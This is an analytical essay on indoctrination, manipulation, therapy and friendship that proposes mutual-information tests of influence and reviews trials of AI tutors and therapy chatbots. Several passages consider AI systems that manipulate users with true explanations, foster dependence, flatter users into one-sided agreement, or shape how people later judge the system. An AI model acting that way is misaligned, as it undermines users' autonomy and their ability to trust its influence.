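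On a second view, indoctrination depends on the teaching method. Teachers indoctrinate when they get students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally, for example by punishing anyone who questions it. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena object that flagrant indoctrinators often teach arguments. A religious school might drill its pupils in the proofs of God's existence and the standard replies to atheists. The school might still have indoctrinated them, even if they could defend their belief at length. Ranalli adds that debate can get in the way of education. A history teacher who staged a debate about whether the Holocaust happened would mislead her class about the evidence.

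I. A. Snook defined indoctrination as teaching with the intention that students believe something regardless of the evidence. Under this definition, a teacher who grew up in a sect and sincerely thinks he is helping his class weigh the evidence is not indoctrinating them, even if every pupil leaves unable to doubt the sect's doctrine. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argued that intention is not necessary and that the debate had neglected the learner's experience. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) attributes closed-mindedness to a system of people with authority rather than to a single teacher and pupil, so there may not be one person whose intention matters.

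Callan and Arena define indoctrination mainly by its outcome, closed-minded belief. In a passage quoted in seminar notes from Pomona College, they argue that it is wrong because the teacher exploits an imbalance of power to violate the student's intellectual self-rule. Harvey Siegel also focuses on the outcome, but for him students are indoctrinated when they hold the belief without regard to evidence.

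The two definitions usually agree, but not always. A woman who once studied the evidence that the Earth is round may now refuse to listen to anyone who thinks it is flat. Her mind is closed, but her belief rests on evidence. A boy who believes whatever his most popular classmate says changes his mind easily, but never because of evidence. Ranalli, who defends a theory like Callan and Arena's, accepts that closed-mindedness about the shape of the Earth may be harmless.

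An auditor could measure this kind of outcome. Suppose 80% of students at each of two schools come to believe that smaller classes improve exam results. The auditor then gives a random half of each school's students a strong study that points the other way. Among the students who read it, belief falls to 30% at the first school and stays at 80% at the second. The mutual information between the new evidence and the students' belief is 0.19 bits at the first school and zero at the second, although both schools had persuaded the same share of students.

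The researcher should also show students a weak study, because students who abandon a belief after reading bad evidence are gullible rather than open-minded. The researcher may be unable to run the test honestly for a well-established fact, because they would have to invent the strong evidence against it.

### Children who cannot yet weigh reasons

J. P. White, quoted in Lang (2009), held that a child should believe something only after seeing good grounds for it. Parents who followed this rule could not teach a two-year-old that biting is wrong. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* describes the resulting dilemma, which is that indoctrination seems bad but also seems unavoidable with very young children.

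Siegel's solution is to distinguish indoctrination from a harmless way of instilling beliefs. Adults teach the alphabet and counting without giving reasons, but they can also encourage children to question everything, including those lessons, once the children are able to. One could instead call this acceptable indoctrination, though the two descriptions may cover the same cases.

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, thought of education as voluntary initiation into ways of thinking with their own standards, which students may later revise if they find reasons to. He was puzzled by how children could "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, finds an answer in the work of John Locke, who thought that people act on their most pressing desire unless they have learned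 to pause and examine it. On Harðarson's reading, this ability depends on habits that adults have to instil, partly through praise and shame, so the right habits make people freer. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, similarly defends Aristotle, arguing that forming habits need not conflict with developing judgement.

Open-minded deliberation may not give children an independent check on their teachers. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that teaching itself develops the capacity for such deliberation. A girl who learned from her parents what counts as a good reason will use their standard to judge what else they taught her. *Does Indoctrination Still Matter* (Hand, 2025) nevertheless rejects the claim that indoctrination is unavoidable.

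If Siegel is right, an auditor may have to wait years for the relevant data, because whether a lesson about sharing indoctrinated a five-year-old depends partly on whether she can question it at fifteen.

### Explanation and manipulation

Stuart Armstrong has argued that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation. An AI system that aims only to inform its user about something important will still simplify, leave out details and emphasise whatever helps the user follow. A clever manipulator would do the same, and might also say only true things. Armstrong concludes that the only difference is whether the user ends up with a better understanding. But he regards rewarding a system for improving people's understanding as rewarding manipulation, because developers would be rewarding it for producing particular mental states.

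One critic replied that this would mean that every teacher who wants her students to understand is a manipulator. Armstrong had also said that understanding is very subtle to measure, but the critic pointed out that teachers seem to manage it. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that we have to use some of our own values to decide whether they are right. He added that as people understand more, they tend to become more individualist and respect tradition less. He likes these changes, but he can see why others would object.

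The critic seems right that influence isn't manipulative just because it aims to change someone's state of mind. Armstrong's point about values is harder to dismiss. A test can show whether a school's pupils understand evolution, but not whether the school should have risked weakening their attachment to their parents' religion.

A person can also be manipulated by an explanation that improves their understanding. In an example adapted from the same discussion, a saver expects fund X to return 3% and fund Y to return 6%, when the true figures are 1.5% and 2%. An adviser proves to him that Y will return only 2%. The saver's beliefs are now more accurate, but he switches to X, which he still expects to return 3%, and ends up worse off. If the adviser earns commission on X and foresaw this outcome, he has manipulated the saver with a true and well-explained fact.

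Armstrong doesn't think the situation is hopeless. Developers could still ban the most extreme practices, and a system whose values were close to ours would have less need to manipulate us.

### Aiming at what people believe

Byrnes rejects one possible way to avoid the problem, which is to build a system that supplies information but has no stake in what people end up believing or wanting. He finds the idea attractive, but argues that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices confusion, works out which step caused it and tries another example. An indifferent system would have no reason to do this, so Byrnes expects its explanations to be incomprehensible or useless.

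The objection is that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also wants his listeners to understand, notices when they are confused and works hard to be clear. Someone watching him teach might not be able to tell him from a good teacher. An auditor who knows the truth can compare it with what the listeners now believe, as in the test of truth against interest. But Byrnes wants very capable systems to work out things that people don't yet know, and in those cases nobody has the answer to compare.

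A designer could perhaps aim for understanding without aiming for agreement. A lecturer on Calvinism can test whether her students can predict how a Calvinist would answer a new question, without needing any of them to become Calvinists. If a system's reward depended only on how well people made such predictions, it would have a reason to explain things well but no direct reason to convert anyone. The separation is less clear in mathematics, where someone who fully understands a proof normally accepts its conclusion. Byrnes also warns that beliefs and desires are entangled, so a system that aims to change beliefs will also affect desires.

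### Three observable signs

An auditor can observe the students even without knowing what the teacher is thinking. Three possible signs of teaching are that students can reject the teacher's view, can handle new problems alone, and need less help as they become more competent.

| Case | Students can reject the view | Students handle new problems alone | Need for help falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mathematics teacher | yes | yes | yes |
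| Chatbot that hands over answers | yes | no | no |
| Sect that punishes doubt | no | only by applying its doctrine | yes |
| Tolerant, sincere believer in a falsehood | yes | no, if the answers can be checked | yes |
| Doctor who advises a patient | yes | no | no |

The doctor lacks two of the signs but has done nothing wrong. Nobody has time to become an expert in everything, so people often have good reason to keep depending on experts.

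A test of the first sign should check whether students reject the right things, and not only how often they disagree, because few students of a good geology teacher will reject plate tectonics. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), students could press a button to dispute an AI tutor's answers to practice questions. They disputed about 11% of the most disputed model's answers in mathematics. Human experts separately judged the practice problems, and the tutors they preferred tended to receive fewer disputes (a rank correlation of 0.71 in mathematics). Students therefore seem to have rejected answers partly on their merits, although a disputed answer was not necessarily wrong.

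### Taking the AI tutor away

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested the second sign by measuring what students could do without the AI. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better during practice than students without access, but 17% worse on an exam without the AI. The harm was smaller for another group, whose version gave teacher-informed support. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this smaller harm is not evidence that the version improved unaided learning.

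Even in a session of about 15 minutes, using AI may make people less persistent and less able to solve problems without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

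Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could copy enough answers to stay in. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, excluded people based on an unaided pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

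How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use it. Those who had access and said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with the control group's 77%, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways despite similar pretest scores.

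AI can also improve assisted work without detectably affecting later performance. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a trial with 153 students in a course on mathematical proof. Students with early access to AI support scored 2.56 points higher on homework (95% interval 0.17 to 4.94). On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others averaged 71.52, but the difference was not significant.

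Other trials found that students did learn. Northcutt and colleagues, who work for the company Handshake AI, gave 2,383 students an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos, followed by an unaided test of questions like those in the GRE, an exam for graduate-school applicants. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21). It did about as well as human tutoring, which raised scores by 0.58 points more (90% interval −1.03 to 2.18). Students took the test straight after the session, so the results are weak evidence of how much they remembered later.

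The difference in control groups probably explains some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues compared AI users with people who practised the same problems alone, which is a much harder baseline to beat than the one in the other trial, where control students spent the hour watching videos unrelated to the exam.

Access to AI can add to what students learn without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations after one learning session, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. The benefit was still present a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the immediate gain may not have been learning. Access didn't change how much students thought they knew, which is a reason to measure learning with tests rather than self-reports.

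Mutual information alone would not show which of these tools taught anyone anything, because it doesn't distinguish helping from hurting. For one of the final problems in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the mutual information between having had access to the AI and solving the problem is about 0.003 bits if a coin toss decides who gets access. It would be the same if the two groups' results were swapped.

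### Falling dependence

Liu and colleagues point out that good mentors adjust how much they help, and sometimes don't help at all, so that the student can eventually manage without them. To measure whether a student's dependence on a tutoring tool is falling, a researcher could withhold its help on randomly chosen problems throughout a term. A single test after the tool is removed can't show this change.

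Suppose students solve 90% of problems with help and 30% without it in the first week. If half the problems come with help, the mutual information between getting help and solving the problem is 0.30 bits. By the end of term, students solve 90% with help and 85% without, and the mutual information has fallen to 0.004 bits. If the help came from a chatbot that only gives answers, the mutual information might stay at 0.30 bits, or rise to 0.40 if the share of problems students solve without help dropped to 20%.

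The effect of further help can fall even though the mutual information between earlier lessons and students' present beliefs remains high, as it will if they remember what they learned, as in the geology class. The researcher also has to check that unaided performance has risen, because the effect of help would fall just as far if students had stopped listening.

A decline in students' dependence on a teacher can distinguish tutoring from doing the work for them, but it cannot distinguish teaching from indoctrination. Converts to a successful sect also stop needing its preachers, because they can apply the doctrine to every new event themselves. In mathematics, an auditor can detect indoctrination by checking whether students' answers are correct. New moral problems have no agreed answers, so someone who teaches values has to be judged mainly on whether students can reject those values and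 whether good objections move them more than bad ones.

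## Therapy and changes a person asks for

Therapy often changes what people feel or want without giving them any new reasons. A woman who is terrified of spiders usually knows that the ones in her house are harmless. In exposure therapy, her therapist might show her photographs of spiders, then a live one in a jar, and eventually have her hold it. The treatment works through repetition rather than argument. Other therapists use hypnotic suggestion or help people form new habits. If manipulation is defined as influence that bypasses reason, much of this would seem to count as manipulation, yet hardly anyone objects to it.

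Therapy for a fear is usually considered acceptable because the patient asked for it. She knows what the therapist wants to change and how, she can stop whenever she likes, and she would rather not be afraid. Mutual information doesn't measure any of this, or whether the influence is honest, so a treatment that stops smokers from wanting cigarettes can score the same as an advert that makes teenagers want them.

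### What consent covers

Public health services openly try to change people's desire to smoke. Kanwal and Tran explain that these services see the desire as partly the product of addiction and misinformation, which makes it a legitimate target. They add that bioethicists use decision-making capacity to distinguish a patient's own preferences from those that coercion or illness produced. This test can be hard to apply because depression, for example, may affect a person's judgement about whether to have it treated. Even when a patient has full capacity, their consent covers only the specific thing they agreed to.

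Motivational interviewing shows why the details of the agreement matter. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing, such as heavy drinkers. The counsellor asks a smoker what he dislikes about smoking, then repeats and develops any reasons for quitting that he mentions, while giving less attention to his reasons for carrying on. If it works, the smoker makes the case for quitting, rather than the counsellor.

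The counsellor is deliberately influencing the smoker in a chosen direction, and he may not notice if he doesn't know the technique. But he came for help with quitting, the reasons are his own, and she could probably explain what she was doing without spoiling the effect. It would be different if he had gone to his doctor about insomnia and she had used the same questions to steer him towards quitting, because he would have agreed to a conversation but not to its direction. A company could also build the method into a chatbot to draw out people's reasons for buying a subscription. To tell these conversations apart, an auditor would have to find out what each person had agreed to.

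Consenting to therapy doesn't always make the resulting change legitimate. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed their patients' problems came from forgotten childhood abuse, and they used hypnosis and guided imagery to try to recover the memories. Some patients came to remember abuse that had never happened. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell showed that suggestion can create a false memory. They gave 24 adults a made-up account of being lost in a shopping centre as a child, alongside true stories from relatives, and about a quarter came to remember the made-up event at least in part.

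Most of these patients probably never gave valid consent, because they had agreed to recover true memories, not to acquire false ones. But warning them of the risk wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose a therapist warns a patient that hypnosis can create false memories, and the patient goes ahead anyway. If the patient then accuses her father of something he didn't do, her consent doesn't excuse the harm to him.

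### Wanting to stop wanting

The other half of the usual explanation is that the person wants to want something different. Harry Frankfurt introduced terms for this in 1971, which lecture notes from Pomona College set out. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move you to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want it to make him take drugs.

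A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has a second-order volition, a desire that her craving not determine what she does. When she smokes anyway, she does what she wants, but she acts on a desire she rejects. Frankfurt would say that she lacks freedom of the will, the ability to have the will one wants. A treatment that removes the craving makes her desires consistent, so on his account it makes her freer.

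The account is less useful when people have no second-order volitions. Frankfurt calls such creatures wantons, a group that includes young children, animals and addicts who have never considered whether they want their craving to move them to act. Someone whose video app has made her impatient with long films may never have considered what kind of films she wants to want. If so, she has no second-order volition that either opposes or endorses the change.

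The smoker's conflict could also end if a tobacco company persuaded her to be proud of smoking, so that she no longer minded the craving. Frankfurt discusses a "willing addict" of this kind, who is delighted with his addiction. The willing addict's will isn't free, since he would crave the drug whatever he thought of the craving, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it "freely and of his own free will". If agreement between the two levels were all that mattered, the company would have helped the smoker about as much as the clinic could. The Pomona notes raise the question of whether it matters how the agreement comes about.

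Byrnes's point that every desire has causes also applies to a person's approval of a desire. *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity* argues in Frankfurt's defense that having a cause doesn't make approval less free. But this doesn't answer the complaint about the tobacco company, which is that the company produced the smoker's approval and profits from it.

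*Smoking & autonomy* points out that appealing to a third-order desire to decide whether a second-order desire is really a person's own leads to an infinite regress, because the same question arises about the third-order desire. Higher-order desires can also be the ones that need changing. Some gay people have asked therapists to make them heterosexual because their community taught them to be ashamed, and they might be freer if they lost the shame and kept their same-sex desire. *Addiction and autonomy* lists other ways to define what someone truly wants, including their all-things-considered judgement and their long-standing values. These can conflict, so an auditor would have to choose between them.

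Recording what people ask for still helps. Suppose half of a life coach's clients ask to become more ambitious and half ask to care less about work. If the coach gives all of them what they asked for, the mutual information between the request and the later preference is 1 bit. If an employer pays the coach to make everyone ambitious, the mutual information is zero. As with the pension advisers, the auditor also has to check that each preference matches the request. The requests give the auditor a standard for preferences, which can't be checked as true or false. But this works only if the requests came from the clients, and a chatbot that talks to someone every day could lead them to make a request and then grant it.

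### Approval before and after

A more general criterion would be that a change is legitimate if the person endorses it. One version requires approval beforehand, but people cannot always know what they are approving. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they teach you something you could only learn by having them and also change what you care about. Her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. If a woman is deciding whether to become a vampire, friends who have already done it might all recommend it, but they would be judging by preferences they acquired when they became vampires.

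Therapy can pose the same problem. A man who has been depressed since childhood may have no idea what he would want if he recovered. He can learn that most patients are glad they had the treatment, but the treatment is part of why they are glad. Paul suggests that people might choose a transformative experience to find out who they will become. The man could accept therapy for that reason, but he would be endorsing the process and its risks, not the preferences he ends up with.

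Approval afterwards avoids this difficulty, since by then the person knows what the change is like. Kanwal and Tran turn it into a formal condition, which they call reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events, including the system's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at the end. The condition is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, as judged by their final preferences. It is high if the person would have preferred some readily available change to the course of events. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

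Brainwashing easily satisfies this condition. A cult that makes its recruits glad they joined gives them the preferences, θ_T, by which they judge the cult. If its methods always worked, D would be zero for every recruit. A good therapist would do worse, because some of her clients would end up wishing they had tried something else. A system required to meet the condition would therefore have an incentive to influence how people look back on what it did to them.

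Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the condition leaves important choices unsettled, including how to detect dissatisfaction and which parts of the past to treat as open to revision. They also require that people's factual beliefs not become less accurate, which would rule out a cult that taught falsehoods about the world. But they exclude moral disagreement from that requirement, so a cult that changed only its recruits' values would meet both conditions. A limit on the size of the change could stop such a cult, but it might also stop a therapist from making a large change her client had asked for.

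Choosing a later end date sometimes helps. Patients who acquired false memories in therapy were often grateful to their therapists at first, but some later withdrew their accusations and sued the therapists. An auditor could ask people again after they have spent a long period away from whoever influenced them. But their new surroundings influence them too, and a former cult member's regret may partly reflect the views of the relatives who helped her leave.

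Some philosophers instead ask whether an idealised version of the person, who knows all the relevant facts and has thought carefully about them, would approve of the change. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of this self. A woman from a strict religious community might become better informed by spending ten years living outside it or studying its theology, and each could leave her with different values. The definition has to specify what she learns, in what order, and whom she talks to. Without those details, someone could defend almost any change a system causes by claiming that she would approve of it if she understood more.

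### Ammann's account of legitimate change

The alternative is to judge the process rather than the person's approval of the result. In *Premise one* (2023), the first in a series of essays on AI alignment, Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable. She goes on to argue that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, depending on how they come about. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power even if its policies are bad.

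In Ammann's main example, several people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable. Ammann proposes that the relevant difference is self-determination, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the process.

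Daniel's case also suggests a reply to Paul. Ammann draws on Agnes Callard's idea that people can act on an inkling of a value before they can fully appreciate it. Daniel doesn't know what loving jazz is like, but he has an inkling of its value and can revise his view after every concert. The depressed man could likewise approve his treatment one session at a time.

A third character, Finley, has no opinion about jazz until a recommender starts supplying a stream of jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz either, and the recommender may have made it harder to stop and reflect. Many real cases of AI influence are probably more like Finley's than like Daniel's or Elsa's.

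Some good changes also seem to require giving up the ability to stop. One commenter compares them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. An addict, for example, might ask a clinic to lock him in for two weeks and ignore any demand to leave. Ammann sees the appeal of such examples, but she would accept missing some good changes to have a rule that prevents much worse ones. Her rule would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, for instance, unless each person could back out.

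The table compares these criteria on five cases.

| Case | Approval beforehand | Approval afterwards | Person can stop along the way | Widely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker asks to lose her craving | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Therapy creates a false memory | yes, to the therapy | yes, until she finds out | yes | no |
| Cult converts a recruit by force | no | yes | no | no |
| Addict asks for a locked ward | yes | usually | not for two weeks | yes |
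| Couple have a child | only to the risk | usually | no | yes |

None of the three criteria matches the last column. The false memory is the hardest case because it can meet all three for years. It is objectionable mainly because it is false, so an auditor needs some way to check for truth even when the person has agreed to everything.

### Preventing change, and binding a future self

Ammann argues that preventing a legitimate change can also be a harm. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop talk, she writes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, and she gives several arguments for the second requirement. One, taken from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. Another is that a society that stopped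 people from pursuing new values would be authoritarian, even if it left their existing values alone.

Ammann adapts her account of how this could happen from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Once people express a value as a number, they pay more attention to whatever the number covers and less to everything else. A student who cares about her grade average may stop noticing whether she is curious. An AI system that optimises for the number strengthens the effect. In Ammann's example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. It picks one that suits his existing tastes, so he is less likely to discover a hobby that would have changed those tastes. A therapy chatbot that aimed only for a better score on a mood questionnaire might similarly help a woman feel content in a career that she would otherwise have come to see as wrong for her.

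This second requirement makes low mutual information an unsafe target, because a system can score zero by keeping everyone as they are. One critic of the requirement argues that no one should want their most basic values to change, and that what Ammann calls value change is only a change in the means to those values. The critic concedes that real people don't clearly separate their basic values from the means to them, which makes the objection hard to apply.

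Another commenter on Ammann's essays tries out simpler rules for which changes are legitimate and finds a problem with each. A rule against directly rearranging the brain would exclude antidepressants. A rule allowing anything people take voluntarily would allow a pill that cures most patients but could give one of them schizophrenia. A third rule would require people to approve the foreseeable results in advance. The commenter tests it with a pill that makes you 1% more like a mass murderer and comes with a million dollars. Each pill makes you more willing to take the next. You could sign a binding agreement to stop after one, but your later self may disagree, and the commenter doesn't know whether it would be legitimate to hold your later self to it.

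The example is a serious problem for an account based on self-determination because it involves both an earlier and a later self. Most people would probably enforce the agreement against someone who had become more murderous. But suppose a woman of 20 signs a contract never to leave her church, and at 40 she no longer believes. Hardly anyone would enforce that contract. The two agreements came about in the same way, so the difference must lie in the values of the later selves. Ammann hoped that looking only at the process would make it unnecessary to judge those values.

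### Trials of therapy chatbots

Participants in trials of therapy chatbots know the program is intended to improve how they feel, so their consent is relatively clear. The trials provide less clear evidence about how much the chatbots help and whether people come to rely on them.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use it for four weeks and could keep using it for four more. Their symptoms fell more than the waiting-list group's at both four and eight weeks. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal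 thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average among participants with depression who used the chatbot, Therabot. Some of that drop would probably have happened without Therabot, since people often seek help when they feel worst.

A general chatbot is a harder baseline to beat than a waiting list. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. On one of two depression scales, the therapy chatbot reduced symptoms by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no intervention, and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44. The chatbots did not differ significantly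 on any measure, and neither had a significant effect on the other depression scale, anxiety or well-being. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, 0.47 standard deviations corresponds to about 0.04 bits, slightly more than for the two articles. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

Instructions made more difference in a smaller trial. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) describes 60 Afghan women who used GPT-4 instructed to be an empathetic listener, used GPT-4 without those instructions, or waited. Anxiety and depression fell significantly in the empathetic-listener group compared with the other two. The groups were too small to conclude much about why this result differs from that of Kuta and colleagues.

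NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-терапевт в кармане* ("An AI therapist in your pocket") describes the largest of these trials, in which researchers at Reichman University assigned about 1,000 Israeli students with symptoms of anxiety and depression to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list. It reports that after 12 weeks, 58% of the Kai users who began with clinical levels of anxiety were in the healthy range, and that Kai had reduced anxiety more than group therapy had. The trial took place during a war, and events may have affected students' anxiety, so the waiting list was a useful comparison.

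Other results are less encouraging. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports no benefit for women during pregnancy and after birth. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. The benefits may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis, which predates the trials described here, that detected no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up.

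These trials provide little evidence about dependence. Kuta and colleagues measured depression, anxiety and well-being, but not whether participants had come to need the chatbot. Heinz and colleagues recorded how long people used Therabot, about six hours on average, and how strongly they bonded with it, which was similar to what patients report with human therapists. In the Israeli trial, 61% of users continued for the full 12 weeks, at about three sessions a week. A therapist might welcome these figures because treatment can't work if patients abandon it, but a chatbot that made people dependent would produce them too. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) name engagement as the aim in their title, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*.

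Researchers also disagree about what dependence is. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological or emotional dependence. Three measured it as a kind of attachment, and the other five used an approach from addiction research. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised study that treated emotional dependence and problematic use as outcomes in their own right, and cautions that heavy use alone cannot explain how chatbots affect people.

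A better test would look at what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* recommends following people for weeks or months and recording how they react when the system is temporarily unavailable, how often they seek reassurance, whether they turn to other people less, and whether they try to manage their emotions alone. As with the tutoring tools, researchers could make the chatbot unavailable on randomly chosen days and check whether its absence matters less as treatment goes on. They would have to exclude people in crisis, who may be the most likely to depend on it. Continued need wouldn't always be a bad sign, since some patients take medication for life and are glad of it. But a patient's gladness is weaker evidence when it comes from conversations with the chatbot they depend on.

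## Friendship and mutual influence

A therapist and a patient usually agree on what they want to change, but friends rarely do. A woman might take up climbing, lose her faith or start voting differently because of a friend, although neither of them planned it and she never agreed to it. Few people would say the friend manipulated her, even if the change is larger than any that therapy would produce.

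### How friends shape each other

In 1998 the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argued that openness to each other's influence is part of what makes two people close friends. *Cracking the mirror* (Lippitt, 2007) describes their view that friends direct and interpret each other. For example, Iris directs a friend by inviting them to the ballet. The friend has no interest in ballet and would not respond in the same way to a new colleague, but gladly goes because Iris likes it. Judy interprets John by teasing him about always wanting to be right. He recognises the trait in himself, it becomes a running joke between them, and he may come to take himself less seriously in general.

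An older view is that friendship rests on shared character or values. Aristotle wrote that "like is friend to like", and that a friend is a second self in whom we can see our own character as in a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* describes several modern versions. On Nancy Sherman's reading of Aristotle, ideal friends work out together how to live, and the resulting values belong to them jointly. Cocking and Kennett accept that friends tend to grow alike, but treat this as an effect of friendship, not its basis. They also think a mirror is too passive an image of friendship. A cautious woman and a reckless man may be friends partly because of the contrast, with each fond of the trait they lack.

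If people choose friends who already resemble them, the mutual information between two friends' tastes can be high before either has influenced the other, as it was for the music recommender and its listeners. If Cocking and Kennett are right, friends can also influence each other without becoming more alike. The cautious woman might grow even more cautious because somebody has to check the ropes. An auditor could use mutual information to detect that change as readily as a convergence, but the result would depend on what the auditor recorded. If Iris stops asking, her friend may never go to the ballet again and not miss it, so a record of evenings out would show an influence that a record of tastes would not.

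### Why detailed consent seems unnecessary

The encyclopedia entry raises a difficulty for Cocking and Kennett. If being open to a friend's direction means accepting whatever the friend suggests, we give up our autonomy to our friends, which is surely not what Cocking and Kennett intend. In practice people are selective. But if a woman accepts a friend's opinion only when she can see for herself that it is true, a mentor or even a stranger could have influenced her in the same way, so the friendship doesn't explain the influence. The entry suggests that we may instead have a duty, other things being equal, to accept some direction from our friends because they are our friends.

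Even if there is such a duty, it doesn't explain why the influence is acceptable. Part of the explanation is probably that people consent to it in general when they become friends and can withdraw by ending the friendship. But people often drift into friendships as children, long before they could know what they were agreeing to.

A friend's motives seem to matter more. Nearly all philosophical accounts of friendship require each friend to care about the other for the other's own sake, and normally to act on that care without an ulterior motive. If Iris turned out to earn a commission on ballet tickets, her invitation and its effect would be the same, but her friend would have good reason to feel used. As with the pension advisers, the difference is in what the advice depends on.

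Someone can be sincerely attached to a friend, though, and still leave him little room to disagree. *Augustine on the Dangers of Friendship* (Nawar, 2015) discusses a close friend whom Augustine had turned away from Christianity when they were both young. The friend fell ill and was baptised while unconscious. When he came round, Augustine made fun of the baptism and was astonished when the friend objected. Nawar argues that Augustine had been treating the friend as a possession, and that this was the first time the friend acted as his own person.

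### Symmetry

Another possible explanation is that friends influence each other about equally, so neither controls the other. The post *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes something similar for AI systems. It favors discussions of values, whether with people or with AI systems, in which both sides have "roughly equal probability of updating". Outside those discussions, the system would supply accurate facts and valid reasoning, and leave the choice of values to the person. The post allows that manipulating someone with extremely dangerous values might be justified, but treats that as a separate subject.

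The post gives no formula, but the transfer entropy in each direction is an obvious candidate. If U and V are the views of two people, we can compare

I(Uₜ;Vₜ₊₁ | Vₜ) with I(Vₜ;Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ)

The left-hand quantity measures the first person's influence on the second, and the right-hand quantity measures the second person's influence on the first.

Suppose two friends discuss many yes-or-no questions, their starting views are independent coin tosses, and they change their minds only when they disagree. If one friend adopts the other's view in a proportion p of disagreements, the influence on that friend is H(p/2) − ½H(p) bits per question.

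| First and second party | Second gives way | First gives way | First's influence on second, in bits | Second's influence on first, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary friends | 20% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mentor and pupil | 50% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Two friends who corrupt each other | 50% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Flattering assistant and its user | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Real friends' views are not independent, and they may have common causes. To separate those causes from influence, a researcher could toss a coin on each topic to decide which friend explains their view and which only listens, and leave some topics undiscussed as a baseline.

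Influence can be one-sided and still be good, as it can be with a mentor. A senior surgeon who deferred to her trainees as often as they deferred to her would be a worse teacher, and her patients would suffer.

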